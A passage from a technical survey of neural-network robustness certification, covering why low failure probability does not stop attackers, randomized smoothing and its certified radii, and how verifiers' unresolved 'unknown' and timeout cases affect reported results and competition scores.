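2. A set of inputs can have a tiny probability under D and still contain failures.
3. An attacker can find such failures by following the slope of the network's output, without having to hit them by chance.

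A tiny violation probability therefore does not protect against an attacker. The second and third premises hold even for very simple classifiers. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each pixel may change by up to 0.1, and the margin falls by the sum of the changes. The margin can then fall by at most 78.4. If it starts at half that, 39.2, uniform random changes bring it down to zero with probability below 10⁻⁴², because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. An attacker who follows the slope of the margin will brighten every pixel, and succeeds on the first attempt by brightening each one by slightly more than 0.05.

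Baluta and colleagues reply that the share of failing inputs is still useful for security. Some defences classify an image by a vote over many noisy copies, so the frequency of failures matters for them. They also point out that the results of attacks change whenever someone invents a better attack. For each image, they measured the largest radius at which PROVERO certified failures to be rare. They compared this radius with the radius at which each of two strong attacks succeeded. The average correlations across their networks were about 0.86 and 0.84.

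That correlation may justify using the measure to compare networks, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can find in any one of them. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

### Random faults and changing conditions

The first premise doesn't apply to sensor noise, vibration or weather, because no attacker chooses them to exploit a network's weaknesses. For these, p is the relevant quantity, and proving that no failure exists may be impossible anyway. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a driverless car. It will almost certainly make some mistakes, and the manufacturer has to decide whether they are rare enough.

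How rare failures need to be depends on how often the network runs. If a camera takes 30 frames per second and each frame independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the system fails about once every nine hours. Real frames aren't independent, so failures would probably come in clusters, with longer gaps between them.

The guarantee also depends on the input distribution staying the same. If the two-neuron network later receives only inputs with x₁ between 0.9 and 1, p rises from 2.56 to 51 percent, even though the bound was correct for the original distribution.

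The bound can allow for a limited shift. If no event's probability changes by more than t between testing and use, then p rises by at most t. With a tested bound of 0.1 percent and t = 1 percent, the new bound is 1.1 percent, and more testing before deployment can't reduce the 1 percent due to the shift. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses robust conformal inference, which enlarges the predicted set to cover every distribution within a stated distance of the sampled one.

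Someone still has to choose that distance, and data from before deployment can't determine it. Operators can record inputs during use and repeat the test on those. For properties that concern only the network's outputs, they don't need to label the new data. But the new bound also applies only while conditions stay as they were during the recording.

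## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a network into a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and takes a vote. It uses these random samples to get a guarantee against every small change to the input, whereas a low violation probability offers little protection against an attacker.

The network f in this scheme is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often under noise:

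g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest

The noise ε adds an independent Gaussian value to each coordinate, with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that the user chooses.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move an input to change the vote. Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability p, and p is above 1/2. Then g returns A at every input whose l2 distance from x is less than

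R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The radius is zero when p is 0.5, about σ when p is 0.84, about 2σ at 0.977 and about 3σ at 0.9987. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a similar guarantee with tools from differential privacy, but their radius was smaller.

### Why the radius holds

If an attacker moves the input by δ, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by δ, and the network f may return A on fewer of them. Given only that f returned A on a share p of the original cloud, the proof derives the largest possible drop in that share.

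The worst f returns A exactly where the cloud thins out most when it moves. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of statistical tests, identifies this region: it consists of the points where the ratio of the old density to the new one is highest. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, this ratio depends only on a point's position along the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The rest is arithmetic:

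1. Before the move, the region contains a share p of the cloud, so its boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations ahead of x.
2. The move brings the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary.
3. The region now contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the cloud.
4. This share is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. If the input moves by 0.5, class A still gets at least 61 percent of the vote.

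A linear classifier has this kind of flat boundary, so its radius equals the true distance to failure. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because for any longer δ, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p whose vote changes.

With more than two classes, a class can win with less than half of the vote. A second version of the theorem covers this case by using the runner-up's probability q:

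R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

For p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, this gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the one-probability formula gives no certificate. Most certificates still use the one-probability formula because it requires a bound only on p. It replaces q with its highest possible value, 1 − p. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) presents a less conservative way to bound several class probabilities together, without extra runs of the network.

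### Smoothness created by the noise

Methods based on a Lipschitz constant need a bound on how fast the network's output can change. Randomized smoothing needs no such bound on f, because averaging over the noise makes the vote change gradually even where f jumps abruptly. If p(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that f assigns to class A, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in the l2 norm. It therefore can't fall to zero, where the vote is tied, within a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p(x)) of x. This gives a second, shorter proof of the theorem.

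The one-input network with the dip shows the effect. Its output is negative only between about 0.533 and 0.567. With σ = 0.1, about 13 percent of the noisy copies of 0.55, the centre of the dip, land in this interval. So g(0.55) is "positive" with p = 0.87, and p is higher at every other input. A narrower dip would get even fewer votes. Goodfellow's steep ramps made CLEVER's estimates wrong because random points almost never landed on them. For the same reason, such regions have almost no influence on a vote.

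The certified radius of 0.11 at 0.55 is correct for g, but the base network f outputs "negative" at 0.55. The certificate applies only to the vote, so someone who certifies g and then runs f once to save time has no guarantee.

### The CERTIFY algorithm

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. Their algorithm, CERTIFY, takes four steps:

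1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and pick the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. Use the count to compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p, with an error probability of 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

CERTIFY needs one set of samples to pick the class and another to bound its probability, because a class that leads in one sample may lead partly by chance. If it used the same copies for both steps, the count would be too high on average and the error probability would be wrong. If the first step picks the wrong class, that class has a probability of at most 1/2, so CERTIFY almost always abstains rather than issuing a false certificate.

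CERTIFY abstains if the chosen class gets fewer than about 50,500 of the 100,000 votes. If the class gets 99,000, the lower bound on p is 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, slightly less than the 2.33σ for p = 0.99.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 99.9931 percent, and the radius is 3.81σ. No result at this sample size can be higher, even for a network that gives the same answer to every input and therefore can't be fooled. Extra samples raise the limit slowly:

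| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues put the number of samples for a radius of 4σ at about 100,000, but their own formula requires about 218,000.

In everyday use, the classifier only has to return a class. The algorithm PREDICT does this with fewer noisy copies of the input than certification does, and abstains unless the leading class is significantly ahead of the runner-up. With 100 copies, an error probability of 0.001 and votes for only two classes, the split must be at least 67 to 33. On ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained 12 percent of the time with 100 copies, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000.

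Attackers can make abstention much more common. Inside the certified radius, p stays above 1/2 but can come very close to it. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of length 0.6 may leave class A with only 53 percent, and 100 copies are rarely enough to decide a vote that close. The certificate still allows abstention, though it rules out a wrong answer up to the stated error probability. Cohen and colleagues suggest a variant of the theorem that would certify a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a stated lead.

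### Teaching the base network to cope with noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier classifies noisy images correctly. In high dimensions, the noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. For example, an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. With σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical l2 length of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194, while the radius certified using 100,000 samples is at most 1.9.

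Networks trained only on clean images fail under heavy noise. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that such a network, smoothed with σ = 0.5, classified only 0.4 percent of ImageNet images correctly without abstaining. Training on noisy images raised this to 56.5 percent. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) goes further by training on adversarial examples against the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49 to 56 percent.

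Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and put a second network in front of it to remove the noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this approach. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. Users can smooth an online image-recognition service without seeing its weights. But the denoisers of the time were weak, and the method certified only 33 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

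Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator whose training consists of removing Gaussian noise from pictures. Such a model works with a series of noise levels, where level t mixes the image x with noise in the form

√αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · noise

To use the diffusion model at a given σ, the researchers find the timestep t where σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ, multiply the noisy image by √αₜ, denoise it and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. They trained neither network.

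Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps and add a little new noise after each. The resulting images look more realistic, but the model adds details that may belong to another class. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the model to estimate the clean image in one step. These images were blurrier, but the classifier classified them correctly more often.

Training the diffusion model on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier classified 60.1 percent of the images correctly when the denoiser had been trained only at that noise level, and 72.3 percent when it had been trained on the full range.

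Two methods build on this. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that the denoiser estimates poorly and train the classifier on the resulting images. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) merge the denoiser and classifier into one network. They first train it to represent an image the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then train it to classify images.

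### Results on ImageNet

Researchers often summarise smoothed classifiers by their average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can make this average as large as it likes. A network that always answers "goldfish" is right about every goldfish, and its radius there grows with σ without limit. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius avoids this problem. The table gives it in percent, for l2 radii with pixel values between 0 and 1:

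| Method | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Best of the methods before diffusion denoising | varies | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | not given |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

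At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 49 percent to more than 70 percent in three years. Diffusion denoising helped less at large radii. At a radius of 3.0, Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy was ten percentage points below that of the best earlier method. They suspect that the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original input when the noise is very strong.

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they tested only 100 images, so a figure of 74 percent has a margin of error of about nine points either way. They also ran Carlini and colleagues' method on the same images, using a classifier trained further on denoised images. Their own method certified six more images at a radius of 0.5, seven more at 1.5 and one more at 2.0.

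The clearest advantage of Lei and colleagues' network over diffusion denoising is speed. They also report better results at every radius, but they compared their network with a rerun of diffusion denoising that used a smaller classifier. The original diffusion denoising results are higher than theirs at radii 0.5 and 1.0.

Each figure in the table comes from the best σ for that radius, so no row describes a single classifier. The 71.1 percent of Carlini and colleagues comes from σ = 0.25. With 10,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius at that noise level is 3.2 × 0.25 = 0.8, so the same classifier can't certify any input at a radius of 1.0.

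These results are much better than those for networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit. At a radius of 1, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3 percent of ImageNet images using a classifier pretrained on additional data, while LipNeXt certified 22.4 percent. But LipNeXt's certificates have no error probability, and each takes one run of the network rather than the 10,000 used for each smoothing certificate.

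### The cost of voting

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for the 50,000 images of the validation set at more than 1,500 hours of GPU time. Diffusion models made certification slower. Lei and colleagues measured almost four minutes per image for one-step denoising, and 52 minutes for a method that denoises in several steps and holds an additional vote. Their own merged network took six seconds with 10,000 samples and reached 62.6 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. PREDICT, which returns an answer without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies in Cohen and colleagues' 2019 experiments.

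*RRISE* is designed to avoid the sampling altogether. It trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote and uses conformal calibration to turn the predictions into radii. A conformal guarantee covers a random new input from the same source as the calibration data, whereas CERTIFY's error probability applies to an image from any source. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitutes that need less computation and have guarantees that hold on average over inputs.

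Lin and colleagues estimate the effect of noise by calculation instead of running the network on many noisy copies of each image. They approximate the network by a linear function near the image, calculate how noise would distribute its scores, and sample from that distribution. This reduced the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, even for networks trained without noise.

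On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, such a network gave the correct class a certified majority on only 8.4 percent of images when tested with real samples, compared with 85.4 percent under the approximation. Real samples measure the actual vote, so most of the radii from the approximation cannot be valid for the smoothed classifier in the theorem. A linear approximation is reliable for small changes, and this noise isn't small. The statistical bound covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but not the error of the approximation itself.

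### More noise, less accuracy

A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. The classifier used by Carlini and colleagues correctly labels 88.6 percent of ImageNet images without noise. With smoothing and denoising, its accuracy fell to 82.8 percent at σ = 0.25, 77.1 percent at 0.5 and 60.0 percent at 1.0.

Noise can also keep the smoothed classifier from ever predicting a class that occupies a small region. In the network with the dip, suppose "negative" is correct inside the dip. The smoothed classifier gives this answer only when σ is below about 0.025, so it never does at σ = 0.1. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that smoothing shrinks bounded and narrow decision regions in general, and that the largest possible radius for a bounded region falls as the dimension rises. For example, if a class fills a ball of radius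 r in d dimensions, σ can't be much larger than r/√d, because otherwise most noisy copies of even the central input will land outside the ball.

Choosing σ separately for each image would help, because the best value differs between images. But the theorem compares votes at neighbouring inputs and requires the same σ for all of them. If σ depended freely on the input, an attacker could change σ by changing the input.

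*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this problem by smoothing twice. A first smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, and CERTIFY gives a radius within which that choice can't change. A second smoothed classifier then uses the chosen σ to label the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, the method took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

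The ImageNet results show a compromise rather than a clear gain:

| Noise | Correct on unaltered images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| σ chosen per image, with further training | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The combined system gives up a few points at small radii so that it can certify some images at a radius of 2.0. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) describes an earlier system that tries several noise levels in turn and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate. The combined system did better at the first three radii, but the earlier system did better at 2.0, with 25.2 percent.

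### High dimensions and the l-infinity norm

An l2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one colour value by all 255 levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8. These are substantial local changes. Changes spread over the whole picture must be far smaller. To cover every l-infinity change of size r in d dimensions, an l2 ball needs a radius of r√d. For an ImageNet picture, an l2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of only

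0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013 ≈ 0.33/255

This is a third of one brightness level, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the same l2 radius allows every value to change by 2.3 levels.

A better proof can't improve this conversion. Cohen and colleagues show that with Gaussian noise, the changes for which p alone guarantees the same prediction form exactly an l2 ball. If the l-infinity neighbourhood is larger than the conversion allows, its corners lie outside this ball, and the guarantee fails there for some base classifier with the same p. To guarantee an l-infinity radius of 8/255 on ImageNet, a common target for small images, CERTIFY would need an l2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, this requires σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

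Cohen and colleagues argue that higher resolution need not weaken the certificate, because larger images tolerate more noise. Enlarging an image from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels turns each original pixel into a block of 16, and averaging over a block divides the noise's standard deviation by four. The classifier can therefore withstand four times the σ, and the l2 radius grows fourfold. But the guaranteed l-infinity radius is the l2 radius divided by √d, which also grows fourfold, so the l-infinity radius doesn't change.

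### Other kinds of noise

The proof needs only the probability of a class under one noise distribution and a limit on how much that probability can fall when the distribution moves. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee in this general form and applies it to attackers who change labels in the training data. Here the perturbed input is the set of training labels, not an image's pixels.

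Uniform noise gives a simple certificate for the l1 norm. Let each coordinate of the noise be uniform between −λ and λ, so that the noisy copies fill a cube. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the old and new cubes overlap except for a share of at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). The winner's probability can't fall by more than this share, so the vote is safe as long as

‖δ‖₁ < 2λ · (p − 1/2)

Matching the noise to the norm clearly helps for l1 certificates on ImageNet. Among the results that Lin and colleagues collect, a 2020 method with uniform noise certified 48.2 percent of images at an l1 radius of 1 and 37.7 percent at a radius of 2. The Gaussian certificates from 2019 also count as l1 certificates, because an l2 ball contains the l1 ball of the same radius. They covered only 37 and 19 percent of images at those radii.

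This approach has not yet succeeded for the l-infinity norm. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Blum and colleagues, whose title states that smoothing might be unable to certify l-infinity robustness for high-dimensional images.

Noise can also differ between coordinates. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, adapt the noise level to each coordinate and report up to 182.6 percent higher certified accuracy at large radii. With such Gaussian noise, the certified region is an ellipsoid. Its guaranteed l2 radius is the length of its shortest half-axis, so a measure that also counts the longer half-axes isn't comparable with the radii in the tables above.

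### Smoothing over transformations

For changes such as rotations, the noise can act on the angle instead of the pixels. The smoothed classifier rotates the image by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the most common prediction. Rotating an image by 5 degrees and then by 7 is the same as rotating it by 12, so an attacker's rotation shifts the distribution of angles. The one-dimensional version of the theorem guarantees that the prediction stays the same for every rotation of less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 10 degrees and p = 0.9, this is 12.8 degrees.

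The noise has one dimension however large the picture is, so the number of pixels doesn't appear in this calculation and the certificate avoids the dimension problem. It covers only rotations, but these can be changes that would be very large in any norm.

Rotating a digital image requires interpolating between pixels and cuts off the corners, so two rotations in a row give a slightly different image from one rotation by the combined angle. The theorem doesn't cover this difference. A strict certificate must also bound this error, for instance by using a second layer of smoothing to make the base classifier robust to small pixel changes.

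## Unknown, timeout, abstain: how unresolved cases are reported

Formal verifiers return "unknown" on some queries, and smoothed classifiers abstain on some inputs. These cases often look alike in a table of results, but they have different causes, and more computing time helps with only some of them.

### Why a case stays undecided

An incomplete verifier can finish in milliseconds without an answer because its bounds are too loose, as interval bounds are in the two-neuron example. More time alone doesn't help, because repeating the calculation would give the same bound.

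A complete verifier would eventually reach an answer, but it may run out of time or memory first. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using default settings as an ordinary user would. The tools without GPU support had an hour and 3 gigabytes of memory per query. On 2,500 queries about MNIST networks with ReLUs, the verifier nnenum failed 746 times, always for lack of memory. With 30 gigabytes, it no longer ran out of memory, but 667 queries timed out.

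Sometimes a tool can't process a network at all. The verifier Neurify returned errors on 1,000 of the same MNIST queries, largely because it accepts images only as arrays with two or four dimensions and many of the networks used three. On 2,500 queries about CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier VeriNet solved 841, or 34 percent. Of the 1,659 failures, only 59 were timeouts and 200 were memory failures. The other 1,400 were errors that mostly concerned the network's structure or had no clear cause. VeriNet solved 76 percent of the queries that didn't end in such errors. Reporting only the 34 percent would hide the fact that a faster computer would hardly help.

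How long a tool runs before returning an inconclusive verdict is a clue to the cause. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gave verifiers 900 seconds per query. They returned more than half of their inconclusive verdicts near that limit, but almost a third within the first few seconds, because many verifiers rejected the query.

Statistical methods give no verdict when they have too few samples. If a class gets 50,300 of 100,000 noisy votes, CERTIFY abstains, although the class may well have a true majority. More samples would resolve most such cases, but the number required grows without limit as the true share approaches one half.

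Counting timeouts doesn't explain why some of those queries are harder than others. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) proposes "difficulty profiles", sets of measurements that help explain why a query times out. In one benchmark of CIFAR-10 networks, for example, at most two verifiers could certify each of seven queries, and all seven had margins that seemed sensitive to changes in a very large number of directions.

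### Neither safe nor unsafe

Counting "unknown" as safe is unsound. If we change the constant in the two-neuron example from 2.5 to 1.99, the property becomes false. Interval analysis gives lower bounds of −1.5 for the original network and −2.01 for the changed one, so the verdict is "unknown" both times. Someone who treated "unknown" as safe would approve the changed network, which has a counterexample.

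Counting "unknown" as unsafe would wrongly label the original network unsafe. This mistake is less dangerous than counting "unknown" as safe, but it understates how robust networks are, some more than others. If two networks are equally robust, the one that is easier for the verifier to analyze will look more robust.

Researchers sometimes leave undecided cases out of their robustness results. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, and checks whether they remain faithful to the network when the input changes slightly. Each check used branch and bound with a 45-second limit. The paper reports robustness only for checks that finished and gives the timeout rates separately: 1 percent on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6 percent on a set of traffic signs, and 5 percent on TaxiNet, an aircraft taxiing task.

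Because the paper gives these rates, readers can calculate how much the unresolved cases could change the success rate. If 80 percent of the finished checks succeeded and 5 percent of all checks timed out, the true success rate would be between 76 and 81 percent. Quoting only the 80 percent assumes that the timeouts would have succeeded at the same rate, which is doubtful because verifiers tend to run out of time on inputs whose margin comes close to zero somewhere in the neighbourhood.

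### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

It is safer to report two numbers. Certified accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier has proved robustness at that radius. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which the best known attack finds no counterexample within the same radius. Robust accuracy, the share on which the network really is correct throughout the neighbourhood, must lie between them:

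certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is the share of unresolved inputs. Certified accuracy correctly counts these inputs as not certified, but they are not necessarily vulnerable.

Researchers usually compute the upper bound by running projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that reduces the margin fastest and moves it back into the neighbourhood whenever it leaves. If the attack is weak, the upper bound is too high. For one of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues solved almost completely, the PGD bound was ten points too high.

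*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes a typical procedure for computing the lower bound. The software first checks that the network classifies the unaltered image correctly. It then tries intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN, and finally runs α,β-CROWN's branch and bound for up to 400 seconds, with an overall limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A longer limit or a faster processor could raise the certified accuracy without any change to the network.

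A different verifier could also change how many cases are left unresolved. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture. A verifier based on linear programming certified 88 percent of the images for one network and 42 percent for the other. The first network had also been trained using linear programming, while the second had been trained using a semidefinite relaxation, so the two figures can't show which network is more robust.

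α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, leaves some cases unresolved that other methods can settle. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) presents a verifier that certified more images on average than α,β-CROWN on the same networks. It took 43 seconds per image on MNIST, compared with 40 for α,β-CROWN, and about 305 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 120.

Combining results from different tools can also lower the upper bound on how many properties hold. Ren and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 100 robustness properties of an MNIST network with 1,024 ReLUs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It proved 51 and found counterexamples to two, leaving 47 unresolved. Oliva, a tool designed to find counterexamples quickly, proved only 39 but refuted ten. Together, the results imply that between 51 and 90 of the properties hold, compared with between 51 and 98 from α,β-CROWN alone.

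### When timeouts could reverse a ranking

For Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99 percent) timed out. Running these one after another would take about 35 days.

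The first three columns of figures come from Ladner and colleagues. The last column is simple arithmetic that is not in their report. The lower end of each range assumes that none of the timed-out images are robust, and the upper end assumes that all of them are.

| Data and l-infinity radius | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
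| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

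The ordinary CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide one's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But the two ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust. If the same share of each network's timeouts were robust, the wide network would be ahead once that share exceeded 74 percent. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so none of the three rankings is certain.

The wide network's problem at 2/255 may therefore be that it is harder to verify. If every query that didn't time out ended in a verdict, CNN-7 classifies about 10.9 percent of the images correctly but is vulnerable on them, compared with about 10.8 percent for the wide version. Most of the difference in certified accuracy comes from timeouts.

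The certified figure may still matter more to someone who has to deploy one of these networks now, because an image on which the wide network might be robust doesn't come with a guarantee. But a researcher can't tell from the certified figures alone whether width makes networks less robust.

### From test images to new inputs

A certified accuracy of 66 percent means the verifier succeeded in the neighbourhoods of 66 percent of the test images. These neighbourhoods make up a tiny part of the input space.

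A user can run the verifier on a new image, but the image has no label, so a proof can only show that the network gives the same answer throughout the image's neighbourhood. That answer may be wrong. The proof also takes too long for a system that has to react in milliseconds.

Without a new proof, the test result supports only a statistical prediction. If new images come from the same source as the 10,000 test images, the verifier should certify about 66 percent of them, give or take one percentage point. With 100 test images, the margin of error would be about nine points. If the source changes, the prediction no longer applies.

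Certified accuracy can also vary widely with the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other random choices, which complicates comparisons of training methods. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the seed. Their accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an l-infinity radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3 percent of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks.

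By comparison, the largest improvements in 11 earlier papers on certified robustness ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing, but their evidence is indirect because they trained their networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained for certification may vary less between seeds.

They also compared each network's results on two sets of 50 images, to test whether a seed that did well on one set would do well on the other. On MNIST the correlation between the two sets was at least 0.97. On photographs of the surface of Mars, where the networks had to detect frost, it fell as low as 0.31. Chance may explain part of the drop, since the networks' results on the Mars images typically differed by about six points, or three images out of 50.

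The seed matters less to someone evaluating one finished network, because the certificates apply to that network's exact weights. But if an engineer trains ten networks and picks the one with the highest certified accuracy, that figure is likely to be too high for new images, so the engineer should measure it again on images that weren't used to choose the network.

### How the competition scores unknown verdicts

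The annual verification competition gives a tool 10 points for each correct "verified" or "violated" verdict. A tool gets no points for a timeout, an error or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organizers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the rescaled scores across all benchmarks. Tools get no bonus for speed, but every query has a time limit.

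With this penalty, a tool that guesses gains on average only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN answered 59 of 60 queries correctly, but its one wrong answer reduced its total to 440 points. Vibecheck answered only 53 correctly and won with 530.

The penalty can outweigh hundreds of correct answers. NeuralSAT resolved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP queries, but 86 wrong or unsupported answers made its total negative, so its benchmark score was zero. The organisers usually discover a false "verified" only if another tool finds a counterexample, so an unjustified "verified" may still earn 10 points.

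The rescaling gives each benchmark equal weight, however many queries it has. One answer on cersyve, which has 12 queries, is worth as much as 90 answers on safeNLP. A tool that can't process a benchmark loses all 100 points, so the scoring rewards tools that support many kinds of network. Rankings can also depend on the scoring rule. When Kaulen and colleagues tried an alternative in 2025, two of the seven tools swapped places.

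The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. These are the results for the top four of the 13 tools and for SuperSimple, which came ninth:

| Tool | Score | Verified | Violated | Penalised | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
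| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |

The last column includes queries that a tool didn't attempt. α,β-CROWN resolved 3,164 queries, or 94 percent. Vibecheck resolved nearly as many, although two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code.

SuperSimple is a basic tool that Kaulen wrote as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of these resolves the query. It resolved 1,551 queries, or 46 percent, without ever splitting a problem into cases. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods matter most when the property is true.

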